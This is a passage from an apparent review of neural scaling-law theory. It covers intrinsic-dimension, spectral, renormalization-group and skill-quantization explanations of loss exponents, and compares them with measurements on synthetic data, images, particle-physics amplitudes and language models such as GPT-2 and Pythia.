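Sharma and Kaplan first tested the theory on artificial data. They used a "teacher" network with random parameters to compute a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it from unlimited random examples.

They estimated d from the activity of each student's last hidden layer, which represents each example as a point. For each point, they measured the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface with locally even density, the share of points for which r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is μ^−d. The share of points with r₂ more than twice r₁ is therefore half on a line and about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions.

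The estimated dimension was close to 4/α_N across the whole range. The exponents were about 5.5 divided by the number of inputs, which Sharma and Kaplan had set themselves, rather than 4 divided by that number. They suspected that random teachers depend on some inputs in too simple a way. When they used the most non-linear of 5,000 teachers, the numerator fell from 5.5 to 4.6.

Two further checks are harder to attribute to other causes. When the loss was the error raised to a power p other than 2, the exponent was about 2p/d, as the cell argument predicts. Adding a six-input teacher to a three-input one gave roughly the exponent of the six-input teacher alone, although the estimated dimension was about the sum of the two teachers' dimensions.

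Results for real images were more mixed. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, matched the formula well, but the power laws were less clear on three other image sets. Other researchers had used stronger networks on CIFAR-10 and measured an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8, which also fits the formula. Bahri and colleagues confirmed 4/d for teachers and students but found the relation "less clear" on standard image datasets.

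For language, Sharma and Kaplan used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They recorded its final-layer activations at the last token of each of 10,000 texts and estimated that these activations had a dimension above 90.

### The dimension that language exponents imply

The formula also runs backwards: an exponent α implies a dimension of 4/α.

| Source of the exponent | α_N | Implied d |
|---|---|---|
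| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 0.076 | 53 |
| Videau and colleagues, new law | 0.23 | 17 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 12 |

Sharma and Kaplan compared their GPT-2 estimate of more than 90 with 53, the dimension implied by the measured exponent of 0.076. They concluded that language obeys the lower bound but is far from equality. The gap looks larger now, because the theory concerns reducible loss and 0.076 comes from a fit to the total loss. Exponents fitted with a floor imply a dimension of 12 to 17, so the GPT-2 estimate is at least five times too large. The bound still holds, since 4/90 is 0.044, but it is too far below the measured exponent to be of much use for prediction.

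Succi and colleagues defend the smaller exponents. They take d to be about 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 4/d = 0.04, not far below the 0.05 to 0.10 that people get from fits without a floor. They argue that the floor dominates the total loss at large scale, so the small exponents are the ones that matter in practice. That may be true of the total loss, but the 4/d derivation does not apply to it. They also conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1, but 4/d is a lower bound, so the exponent could be larger.

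A dimension as high as 53 would also undermine the derivation. With a billion parameters, cells of width N^(−1/d) would be about two-thirds as wide as the cube, and there is no reason for the error in such large cells to follow the small-cell rule in step 2. With d = 12, the cells would be about 0.18 times as wide as the cube, which is more plausible but still coarse.

### Tests with a known dimension

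Particle physics provides data whose dimension follows from the laws of motion. When particles collide, a function called the scattering amplitude determines how likely each outcome is. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, so physicists train networks, known as surrogates, to approximate it. Each of the n outgoing particles has three components of momentum, and conservation of energy and momentum removes four degrees of freedom, so the data has dimension d = 3n − 4. The data has almost no noise, so the loss floor is close to zero and hardly affects the fit.

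In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates for eleven processes on up to about a million examples. The table gives the data exponents for their largest standard network, which has a million parameters.

| Outgoing particles n | d | 4/d | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.72 and 2.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.23 to 1.93 (five processes) |
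| 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 1.00 (three processes) |
| 5 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The exponent falls steadily as d rises. The three processes with four outgoing particles involve different mixtures of photons, gluons and heavier particles, yet their exponents are within 0.07 of each other. This is good evidence that the exponent depends on dimension and is insensitive to much of the other physics.

The formula itself fits the data less well. For three or more particles the exponents are 1.5 to 2.4 times 4/d, which the bound allows. Bahl and colleagues expected something like this, because a network can capture some of the curvature around each example as well as the slope. But the product of α_D and d ranges from about 3.4 to more than 8, so replacing the 4 with another constant would not fix the formula. Three-particle exponents also vary from 1.23 to 1.93 at the same d, so some other property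 of the function or the training must matter.

The exponent for one two-particle process falls below the bound. Bahl and colleagues suggest that sharp peaks in the amplitude cause this, and the process with the sharper peaks does have the lower exponent of the two. The derivation assumes bounded curvature, so it could plausibly fail where the peaks are sharp.

Architecture also affected the exponent. A transformer designed around the symmetries of relativity had an exponent of 0.91 on the five-particle process, compared with 0.77 for the standard network. On one of the three-particle processes, the transformer's exponent was lower than the standard network's (1.30 versus 1.93), though Bahl and colleagues attribute that result to poor tuning.

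They also forecast how much data a four-particle surrogate would need to reach a loss of 0.001. Two low-compute training runs gave an exponent of 0.94 and a correct forecast of 17,000 examples. Using 4/d = 0.5 instead would have given 560,000.

A much simpler problem violates the bound by more. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to compute y = x², for which d = 1 and α_N should be at least 4. ReLU networks began with an exponent of 4, but it soon fell to 1. Networks with a smoothed version of ReLU had an exponent of 1 throughout. A single smoothed unit can represent x² almost perfectly, but training did not find that solution. Liu and Tegmark proposed that a wide network instead averages many independent approximate solutions, though they have since called this theory questionable while standing by the measurements.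 The error that falls more slowly eventually dominates, so an exponent of 1 would mask 4/d in such networks only when d is below 4.

Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, found a task with no power law. Their networks learned modular addition, where sums wrap around at a prime number p, as hours do on a clock. The task has two inputs, so the naive dimension is 2 and the predicted exponent is also 2. Across eight primes from 23 to 113, the test loss fell exponentially with network width towards a floor. Power laws fitted much worse and gave exponents between 2.87 and 4.20, which imply dimensions of 0.95 to 1.39. The rate of the exponential depended strongly on weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, but with enough data it hardly depended on p.

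The known exact solutions for modular addition place the p numbers at equal intervals around one or more circles. The cell argument fails here because these points are isolated, with no surface between them to divide more finely. Natural data is very different from modular addition, so the result limits where the theory applies but does not refute it for photographs or text.

### Whether text has a manifold

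Text consists of discrete tokens, so no sentence is a tiny distance away from "the cat sat". It is therefore unclear what surface a language model could be dividing into cells.

Sharma and Kaplan's definition gives a partial answer because it depends on the task as well as the data. For a language model, the manifold contains only the features needed to predict the next token. The network turns tokens into continuous activity, and the probabilities it has to predict can vary smoothly even though the tokens are discrete. A percolation model of data also has a regime in which a manifold arises. But under Sharma and Kaplan's definition, researchers have to measure d inside a trained network, and a dimension that depends on the trained model is a weaker explanation than one they could measure before training.

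Estimating d is also hard. In Sharma and Kaplan's tests on artificial shapes, the neighbour method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions but usually underestimated d beyond that, because high-dimensional data is too sparse. If 10,000 points are spread over a 53-dimensional cube, their typical spacing is more than 80% of the cube's width, so even the nearest neighbours are far apart. Underestimation would make the problem worse for language, since the estimate for GPT-2 is already far above 12.

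The estimate also depends on which points are sampled. When Sharma and Kaplan used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead of tokens from separate texts, they estimated a dimension of about 7. They suggest that the manifold has different structure at different scales, in which case a single d may not describe it.

Kam and colleagues show that the method can return a dimension even when there is no manifold. In the exact solutions for modular addition, every point has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so r₂/r₁ is always 1 and the dimension is undefined. Adding a little noise to a single-circle solution gave an estimate of 65, and ten times as much noise gave 6.5. With the same noise, the estimate for a real two-dimensional surface stayed near 2. For one trained network, they obtained a dimension of 68 in a 64-dimensional space. They recommend checking that the distance ratios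 follow the expected distribution and that the estimate is stable when the scale changes. In the amplitude tests, however, the same kind of estimate was close to 3n − 4 in well-trained networks, so the method can work when a low-dimensional manifold exists.

Some evidence suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task. Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones, and α_D did not visibly change. Adding random noise to the images of a similar dataset changed α_D strongly. If text behaves the same way, researchers might be able to estimate the relevant dimension from the text itself, without first training the model whose exponent they want to predict.

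## Spectra of natural data, and a renormalization calculation built on them

A dataset's spectrum records how much the data varies in each of many directions, so it describes the data more fully than intrinsic dimension, which is a single number. The spectra of images and text fall roughly as power laws, and several theories derive a scaling exponent from how steeply the spectrum falls. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel built a renormalization calculation on such a spectrum. The calculation removes fine detail, rescales what is left and has a fixed point.

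### Power laws in images and text

To find the spectrum of a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs, researchers subtract the average photograph from each one. Then, for every pair of the 3,072 numbers that make up a photograph, they average the product of the pair over the set. These averages form a 3,072 by 3,072 table called the covariance matrix. Neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so many entries are far from zero. But there are always 3,072 perpendicular directions, each a fixed pattern of pixels, along which the photographs' variations are uncorrelated with one another. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues listed from largest to smallest are the spectrum. In photographs, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues are broad areas of light and shade, and those with the smallest are fine texture.

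Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, plotted the spectra of CIFAR-10 and of a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the text they used GPT-2's embedding, which has 768 numbers per token. From about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, both spectra follow an approximate power law,

λ_k ∝ k^−(1+a),

with a greater than zero. (This a has nothing to do with the a in C^a, the growth of the best model size with compute.) Statisticians often look for a gap in a spectrum, so that they can keep a few large eigenvalues and discard the rest as noise. These spectra have no gap.

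*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) fits CIFAR-10 with a slope of 1.29 over the first 100 eigenvalues and 1.35 over a range that starts and ends further down the spectrum, so a is about 0.3. The text spectrum is harder to interpret because GPT-2's embedding is itself learned, and because the covariance describes single tokens and so omits how a token depends on earlier ones.

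Theorists usually replace the covariance matrix with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two examples as a particular network represents them. A kernel also has eigenvalues, and its eigenmodes are functions of the input, ordered from easiest to hardest for the network to learn. In one infinite-width limit, called lazy training, the kernel does not change during training and the network behaves like linear regression on fixed features. The theory then needs only the eigenvalues λ_k and the coefficients y_k, which measure how much of each eigenmode is in the target, the function the network has to learn.

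### Which modes the data can teach

Suppose both lists are power laws, with λ_k = k^−(1+a) and y_k² = k^−(1+b). A large b means the target depends little on the fainter modes. The network minimizes squared error on D examples plus a ridge, which is a penalty of fixed strength κ on large parameters. Peraza Coppola and colleagues derive the loss exponent from these assumptions in three steps.

1. The trained network's average output contains a fraction λ_k/(λ_k + κ/D) of the coefficient y_k. The fraction is close to 1 if λ_k is well above κ/D, and close to 0 if λ_k is well below it.
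2. The boundary is at λ_k = κ/D, which means k* = (D/κ)^(1/(1+a)). Roughly speaking, D examples teach the network the first k* modes.
3. The remaining error is the sum of y_k² over the modes beyond k*, which is about k*^(−b)/b.

The loss therefore falls as D^(−b/(1+a)), and α_D = b/(1+a).

Suppose a = 1, b = 0.6 and κ = 1. With 10,000 examples, the network learns about 100 modes, and the unlearned modes hold 4.6% of the target's variance. With a million examples, it learns about 1,000 modes, and the unlearned modes hold 1.2%. A hundred times more data therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 100^0.3, or four, as the formula predicts. The cutoff is not actually sharp, but using the exact fraction from step 1 lowers the loss by about 18% at every D, which changes only the coefficient.

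The formula requires b to be positive, since the target would otherwise have infinite variance. It also requires b to be less than 2(1+a), because above that value small errors in the leading modes outweigh the tail and the loss falls as D^−2. The formula describes the average of many trained networks. When training is noisy, individual networks scatter around that average, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues find that this scatter adds an error falling as D^(−a/(1+a)), which eventually dominates if a is smaller than b.

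The exponent of 0.3 in the example above depends on the fixed ridge. With no ridge and no noise, D examples can determine about D modes rather than the square root of D, so the tail falls as D^−b and the exponent doubles to 0.6. Bahri and colleagues analysed this case for targets that give all features weights of similar size, which makes b equal to a, and found α_D = α_N = a. A ridge that changes the exponent is a relevant perturbation in the physics sense, so predicting α_D requires knowing something about how the network was trained, as well as the spectrum and the target.

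### Equal exponents for parameters and data

Maloney and colleagues built a model in which both N and D are limited. Each example comes from M hidden variables whose variances follow the power law. The network combines them into N random features, which it never adjusts, and fits the target by linear regression on D examples. M is much larger than N or D. According to Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, the loss in this framework is proportional to

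(1/N + 1/D)^a.

Parameters and data have the same exponent because N features can represent about N modes and D examples can determine about D, so the smaller number sets where the unlearned tail begins. Scaling with the more plentiful resource has only the variance-limited exponent of 1. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls that exponent trivial and attributes the non-trivial exponents to power laws in the input covariance and the target.

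With suitable regularization, the best policy in the model is to increase N and D in proportion, as Hoffmann's group found for language models. The formula also has the same form as Videau and colleagues' loss law, with k = a and inner exponents of 1. But the inner exponent they fitted for N in language models was far below 1, so real models pass from one limit to the other much more gradually.

In this account, nonlinearity extends the power law to more eigenvalues. A linear operation on CIFAR-10 photographs cannot produce more than 3,072 non-zero eigenvalues, so the power law would end there. Maloney and colleagues applied ReLU to random combinations of the pixels of 15,000 photographs, and the power law continued past that limit as they added features. The model still breaks down if N or D exceeds M, and they did not know how large M is for natural images or text.

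They describe one of their main results as a "lack of universality". Data whose eigenvalues are all equal produces no scaling law, and changing *a* changes the exponent. Physicists would not count this as one universality class, but it is a clear version of the data-dependent claim, and researchers can measure *a* before training.

### Rare features

Two datasets can have the same spectrum and still take different amounts of data to learn. Sous and Winer give the example of "pheochromocytoma", a word that rarely appears in text but is very informative when it does. A rare, strong feature can have the same variance as a weak one that is always present, so the covariance matrix does not distinguish them.

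In Sous and Winer's model, feature j is non-zero in a share j^−(1+s) of the examples, and its variance falls as j^−(1+a). N parameters still capture about N modes, so α_N = a. But D examples contain feature j only about D·j^−(1+s) times, so most features beyond j = D^(1/(1+s)) never appear, and the network has no way to learn their weights. Summing the tail from that point gives

α_D = a/(1+s).

If s is zero or negative, the exponents are equal again. With s = 1 and a = 2.3, only about 180 features appear in a set of 10,000 examples. The theory then predicts α_N = 2.3 and α_D = 1.15.

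Sous and Winer also passed data of this kind through a frozen random layer of ReLU units. They measured α_D ≈ 1.2, close to the linear theory's prediction, but α_N fell to about 1.5, below the theory's prediction. When every feature was always active, both exponents were about 1.5. The asymmetry between the exponents therefore persists with a nonlinear layer.

It is doubtful that language models show this asymmetry. Sous and Winer cite the smaller α_D in Hoffmann's original fit, but in the corrected fit α_D is slightly larger than α_N. Strong sparsity would also change the best use of compute. If compute is N times D, s = 1 implies the best model size grows as the cube root of compute, while most recent estimates for language models are close to the square root. Developers usually train language models with only a few passes over the data, which Sous and Winer note may hide the effect.

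### Features that change during training

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) allows the features to change while keeping the model simple enough to solve. The network starts with N random features, and training adjusts their strength at a rate set by a parameter γ. When γ = 0, the network is lazy, meaning its features stay fixed. For any γ, the model restricts the network to functions in the span of its original N features, since otherwise a network with one feature could fit the whole target.

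Each training step uses fresh examples, so the number of steps t plays the role of D. A lazy network learns mode k once λ_k·t exceeds about 1. So 1/t replaces κ/D, and the loss falls as t^−β, with the same exponent β = b/(1+a) as with a fixed ridge.

Feature learning changes this exponent only if β is less than 1. Bordelon and colleagues call such tasks hard, and report that real datasets usually fall into this group. On a hard task the kernel keeps growing throughout training, which speeds up the learning of faint modes. The new exponent χ follows from a consistency argument:

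1. If the loss falls as t^−χ, the kernel grows as t^(1−χ).
2. By step t the network has learned the modes for which λ_k·t^(2−χ) exceeds about 1.
3. The tail beyond those modes falls as t^(−β(2−χ)).

The exponents in steps 1 and 3 must agree, so χ = β(2−χ), which gives

χ = 2β/(1+β).

For very hard tasks, χ is nearly double β. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.6, β is 0.3 and χ is 0.46. The same data can therefore give quite different values of α_D. Feature learning leaves α_N at 0.6, because the network still has only N features.

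| Training on data with a = 1, b = 0.6 | Modes learned from D examples | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| To convergence, fixed ridge | about D^0.50 | 0.30 |
| To convergence, no ridge or noise | about D | 0.60 |
| One pass, fixed features | about D^0.50 | 0.30 |
| One pass, feature learning | about D^0.77 | 0.46 |

The rate of feature learning, γ, does not affect χ as long as it is above zero. A smaller γ only delays the change of slope until roughly t = γ^(−1/(1−χ)), which in this example is about 370,000 steps for γ = 0.001. An experiment that stops before then measures the old exponent. A weak relevant perturbation in physics behaves in the same way.

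Bordelon and colleagues tested the prediction on ordinary nonlinear networks. It was accurate for functions on a circle and for a large set of computer-generated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, convolutional networks matched it at first but later improved faster than predicted, so they evidently do more than reweight their initial features.

The circle experiments also show that the exponent can depend on architecture. A smoother activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies) makes the kernel's eigenvalues fall faster. If the target has amplitude 1/k at each frequency k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.67 for ReLU and 0.40 for the square of ReLU on the same data. Bordelon and colleagues confirmed experimentally that changing the activation function changes the slope.

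### What random layers preserve

A point on a circle has only two coordinates, so there is no power law in the inputs for a network to inherit, and the activation function determines the spectrum. Paquette and colleagues studied inputs that already have a long power-law spectrum. They consider Gaussian data with eigenvalues falling as j^−(1+a), pass it through a layer with random weights and apply a polynomial activation function of degree p. They prove that nearly all the eigenvalues of the output follow

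(log^(p−1)(j+1)/j)^(1+a),

up to constant factors. The layer therefore preserves the exponent, apart from a logarithmic correction.

Their simulations suggest that the result holds beyond the theorem's assumptions. The leading part of the spectrum kept its slope with ReLU and with a step function. Replacing Gaussian inputs with random signs, heavier-tailed numbers or real CIFAR-10 images also left the slope almost unchanged. So for a wide random layer, the particular weights, the choice of common activation function and most properties of the data other than its covariance are irrelevant to the spectral exponent. They can still affect the loss, as the rare features show.

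In practice the logarithms are a problem. For data with a true slope of 1.31, fits to the 11th through 200th eigenvalues after a quadratic or cubic activation gave slopes of only 1.06 to 1.17. The loss exponent depends on a, which is the slope minus one, so even the mildest of these changes lowers a from 0.31 to 0.17. In Maloney's model that would nearly halve the exponent. (Very steep spectra may be less robust, since Sous and Winer's ReLU layer lowered α_N from a predicted 2.3 to 1.5.)

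Trained layers differ from random ones. The CIFAR-10 images had a slope of 1.35. After training, the slope in the last layer was 1.40 in a residual network, 1.46 in a simpler convolutional network and 1.53 in a fully connected network. Paquette and colleagues point out that logarithmic corrections alone could produce a drift of this size. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) argue against a purely data-driven explanation because it implies that different architectures trained on the same dataset should have similar power laws, and the earlier measurements they cite, mostly of weight matrices, do not show this.

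Hodgkinson and colleagues propose a random-matrix model in which the power law has three independent sources: correlations in the data, a reduction in training noise, and structure that the network imposes on the directions of its eigenmodes. If they are right, the data's covariance alone is not enough to predict an exponent.

### Renormalizing a wide network

Peraza Coppola and colleagues start from the same ingredients: a power-law kernel, a power-law target and a fixed ridge κ. They assume noisy gradient descent that continues until the parameters settle into a steady random distribution. For an infinitely wide network, the probability of a particular output is then proportional to e^S, where

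S = −½ Σ f_k²/λ_k − (D/2κ) Σ (f_k − y_k)²

and f_k is the amount of mode k in the output. The first sum keeps faint modes small, and the second pulls every mode towards the target. Physicists use similar expressions for a fluctuating field, with one term that penalizes short wavelengths and another that treats all wavelengths alike. This similarity suggests a notion of scale, in which modes with small eigenvalues count as fine detail.

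The calculation then follows Wilson's procedure.

1. **Integrate out.** Let Λ be the number of the faintest mode. Average over all modes from Λ/ℓ to Λ, where ℓ is slightly greater than 1, and remove them from the description.
2. **Rescale.** Multiply the remaining mode numbers by ℓ, so that they again run up to Λ, and rescale the outputs so that the first sum keeps its form.
3. **Read off the change.** The coefficient D/κ has grown by a factor of ℓ^(1+a).

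D/κ is thus a relevant quantity with y = 1+a, much like the temperature deviation in a magnet. Peraza Coppola and colleagues repeat the steps until they have removed every mode the network cannot learn, at a total rescaling of ℓ = Λ/k*. The loss scales as ℓ^b and therefore as D^(−b/(1+a)), which agrees with the simple tail sum.

Up to this point the renormalization group has only confirmed a known answer. It becomes useful when the network is not infinitely wide. An infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Finite width, or a loss that is not exactly squared error, adds other terms to S. The simplest is a quartic interaction, proportional to (f − y)⁴ averaged over the data, with a strength U. For eigenmodes like those of the data they examined, it reduces approximately to

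D·U·[Σ (f_k − y_k)²]².

The theory of the Ising magnet also has a quartic interaction, but its four factors are all taken at the same point in space. Here every mode interacts with every other mode, however far apart they are in the list.

This difference undermines the usual definition of relevance. In a magnet, each deviation from a fixed point has its own y, often called a scaling dimension. In the network, how fast the interaction grows depends on how it is used in a calculation. If the averaging pairs a mode with itself, one of the sums disappears, along with a factor of ℓ. A correction that includes the interaction n times can therefore grow by anything from ℓ^(n(y−1)) to ℓ^(ny). Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the range from y−1 to y a scaling interval. An interaction is definitely relevant if the whole interval is positive, and definitely irrelevant if the whole interval is negative.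 They focus on the case b = 1+a, for which the interval runs from 1+2a to 2+2a, so the quartic interaction is relevant.

### Universality at large data

A relevant interaction would normally prevent universality, because it grows each time the procedure removes detail. But a network with more data learns more modes, which leaves fewer to remove, so the procedure stops sooner and the interaction grows less. As D increases, the interaction's effect on the learned modes fades and the network approaches the Gaussian process. This is similar to asymptotic freedom in particle physics, where the force between quarks weakens at very short distances. Universality in a magnet appears at large distances, whereas here it appears as more data lets the network resolve finer detail.

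The result is a limited form of universality. Networks with different values of U, because they differ in width or slightly in their loss function, have the same α_D at large D if they share a, b and the treatment of the ridge. Since a and b can take any positive value, the classes form a continuous range. This supports the data-dependent claim for these networks, although a is a property of the kernel and so can depend on architecture as well as data.

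The fixed point is also simpler than the one that gives the Ising exponents, where interactions remain important at every scale. Peraza Coppola and colleagues find no conventional counterpart to the Ising fixed point. Their exponents come from the Gaussian fixed point, where power counting is enough to determine them, as in Landau's theory.

Convergence is slow. In their simulated example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the correction that decays most slowly shrinks only as D^(−1/6) relative to the leading term, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. They warn that such corrections may be significant at any realistic D.

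The calculation is still useful at finite D. For each mode, it predicted the error more accurately than the Gaussian theory did. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also used it to match a network trained on 1,000 examples with one trained on 500, by adjusting κ and U so that both networks lay on the same renormalization trajectory. The errors in the shared modes then agreed relative to the size of the training set. This prediction goes beyond fitting a power law, although it relied on strong regularization.

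The fixed point becomes unstable if b is negative, because one correction scales as D^(−2b/(1+a)) and then grows faster than the leading term, which scales as D^(−b/(1+a)). Peraza Coppola and colleagues regard this instability as consistent with Bordelon's finding that feature learning changes the exponent on hard tasks. But in this notation, Bordelon's hard tasks are those with b less than 1+a, which includes many positive values of b, such as the b = 0.3 of the simulated example. A negative b would also mean that the target's variance grows without limit as more modes are included, which a real dataset can show only over a finite range. The instability therefore doesn't explain why feature learning changes exponents on ordinary data.

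Renormalization can also be applied to the course of training. *When Does Learning Renormalize?* (Zhang, 2025) groups the error into bands by the size of the kernel eigenvalues and follows its movement between bands. This movement must follow a power law if gradients spread locally through the network, distant parts of the network start out nearly independent, training is stable, and the exchange between bands depends only on the ratio of their eigenvalues. The result depends mostly on the last condition, which comes close to assuming that no scale is special, a fact that a theory of scaling laws should explain. Zhang argues that very deep residual networks can satisfy this condition, but does not claim that they must or that power laws are universal.

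### The distance from language models

All these calculations describe networks that differ from language models in important ways. Maloney's features are fixed, Bordelon's are linear combinations of the initial ones, and Peraza Coppola's network departs only weakly from a Gaussian process. All three use squared error or something close to it, whereas developers train language models on cross-entropy, usually with adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each parameter. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also ignore random differences between training sets, so their training and test losses are equal and the network cannot overfit.

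Maloney and colleagues answer that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, because their model reproduces the power laws and plateaus of language models without it. This is a reasonable argument about the form of the laws, but it has little bearing on the exponents, which feature learning changes in Bordelon's model.

Bordelon and colleagues predicted the exponents of some trained nonlinear networks from the kernel at the start of training. Their formula also implies that feature learning preserves the ranking of architectures, since χ increases with β. Developers might then be able to compare architectures with less compute by using their lazy versions, though Bordelon and colleagues say this prediction needs much more testing. They also say their theory does not cover cross-entropy or adaptive optimizers, among other things.

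Peraza Coppola and colleagues give the most ambitious answer. They treat cross-entropy, finite width and finite learning rates as different sources of extra terms in S. In physics, very different microscopic causes often produce the same leading term with different coefficients, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues think this is plausible for networks too. Earlier work on many architectures found that kernel fluctuations account for the leading effects of feature learning, so they expect their qualitative conclusions to carry over. This is persuasive for networks close to the Gaussian limit, but a large language model may be too far from it for the leading terms to be enough.

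Text poses another problem because, as Greenspan and colleagues note, the hierarchy a language model learns, from grammar up to topic and tone, need not match the order of a kernel's eigenmodes. A test of b/(1+a) on language would need a kernel that compares whole passages and a measurement of how much each of its eigenmodes contributes to predicting the next token, and the spectrum of Wikipedia's token embeddings provides neither.

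## Discrete skills learned in order of frequency

Predicting text takes many abilities, such as arithmetic to continue "2534 + 7261 =" and some physics to follow a conversation between two physicists. Several theories treat these abilities as separate skills that a network either has or lacks, and derive the scaling exponent from how often each skill is useful. Skills play the same role in these theories as eigenmodes do in the spectral theories.

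### The tail of unlearned skills

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed the simplest version. Each example contains one feature from an infinite list, and the learner memorizes the label that goes with it. The learner fails only on features it has never seen, so its expected error after D examples is

Σ θ_k (1 − θ_k)^D,

where θ_k is the frequency of feature k. If θ_k falls as k^−(1+α), the unseen features are mostly those rarer than about 1/D, and the error falls as D^−α/(1+α).

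Hutter asked whether power laws are universal or depend on the data. In this model, many distributions give a power law, but usually with an exponent of 1, even when the frequencies fall exponentially. An exponent well below 1 requires a long tail of rare features.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, added limits on the size of the network. They make three assumptions:

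1. Knowledge comes in indivisible units, or quanta, such as a fact or an algorithm. A network has either learned a quantum or not.
2. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first.
3. Quantum k helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+α).

In the basic model each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on that prediction by a fixed amount. After the network has learned n quanta, its reducible loss is proportional to the tail

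Σ_{k>n} k^−(1+α) ≈ n^−α/α.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta learned is proportional to N, which gives **α_N = α**. To learn a quantum, the model needs a minimum number of examples that use it. About D·n^−(1+α) of D examples use quantum n, so the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(1+α)), which gives **α_D = α/(1+α)**. Training steps have the same exponent as data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

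The capacity and number of examples each quantum needs affect only the coefficients. Michaud and colleagues also tried other assumptions about how much loss each quantum removes, and these added at most a logarithmic factor. This is a very simple form of the data-dependent claim, in which the exponents depend on the data only through α.

With α = 0.34, the data exponent is 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. Halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times as many quanta, and therefore 7.7 times as many parameters but 15 times as much data, because the additional quanta are rarer than the earlier ones but no larger. (Sous and Winer's theory of rare features gives the same exponents if every feature is equally strong when it appears.)

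Unlike the formula for α_C, this result ties α_N to α_D, so measurements can contradict it. Hoffmann's published exponents, 0.339 and 0.285, are closer to it than to equality. The corrected fit is closer to equality, since its α_N of 0.348 implies an α_D of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366, roughly five standard errors higher. The model also implies that the best model size grows as C^(1/(2+α)), or C^0.43 here, whereas most recent estimates are close to C^0.5. Michaud and colleagues also compared their formula with exponents from several other studies, but judged those results too messy to settle the matter.

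### Five hundred parity problems

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with known quanta. Each input had 500 control bits, only one of which was on, followed by 100 task bits. Each control bit was assigned three task bits, and the network had to predict whether the sum of the three bits assigned to the active control bit was odd or even. The frequency of the kth most common subtask was proportional to k^−1.4, so α was 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units.

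The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly as an approximate power law. Sudden gains in individual skills can therefore produce a smooth scaling law, at least when the experimenters choose the right skill frequencies.

The measured exponents did not match the theory well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. One reason is that the time to learn a subtask grew as the −0.81 power of its frequency instead of the −1 power, which alone would raise the predicted exponent to about 0.35. Using only 500 subtasks probably steepened the curve too, because it cut off the tail of rare subtasks. Once a network has learned ten subtasks, the exponent relating the remaining loss to the number learned should already be 0.51 instead of 0.4.

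In runs with other values of α, the parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The data exponent was much too high for small α, although the number of subtasks learned did grow roughly as D^(1/(1+α)). Michaud and colleagues think this mismatch arose because training stopped before the networks had learned every subtask they could.

### The search for quanta in Pythia

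Nobody knows the quanta of natural language in advance. Michaud and colleagues looked for them in the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. The largest model did not fit the trend, but the loss of the six smaller ones fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall as k^−1.083. The fit did not include a loss floor, so the exponent of 0.083 is too low.

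"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" analyzed 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and with confidence. It computed the gradient for each token, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. Two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients, so it grouped the tokens by gradient similarity. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest group, size fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the expected −1.083.

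Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in this slope at 0.2 or more and call the result tentative. A slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 is consistent with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both Kaplan's 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the parity data, where the true slope is −1.4. The choice of tokens is also a problem, because the smallest model had already mastered all of them, and the improvement of larger models depends on skills it lacks.

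The loss on individual tokens gives limited support for discrete learning. On some tokens, it dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud's group interprets this as many quanta contributing to one prediction. They concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had no repeated runs. During training, the loss of the Pythia models fell with exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, below the 0.077 that the theory predicts from α = 0.083.

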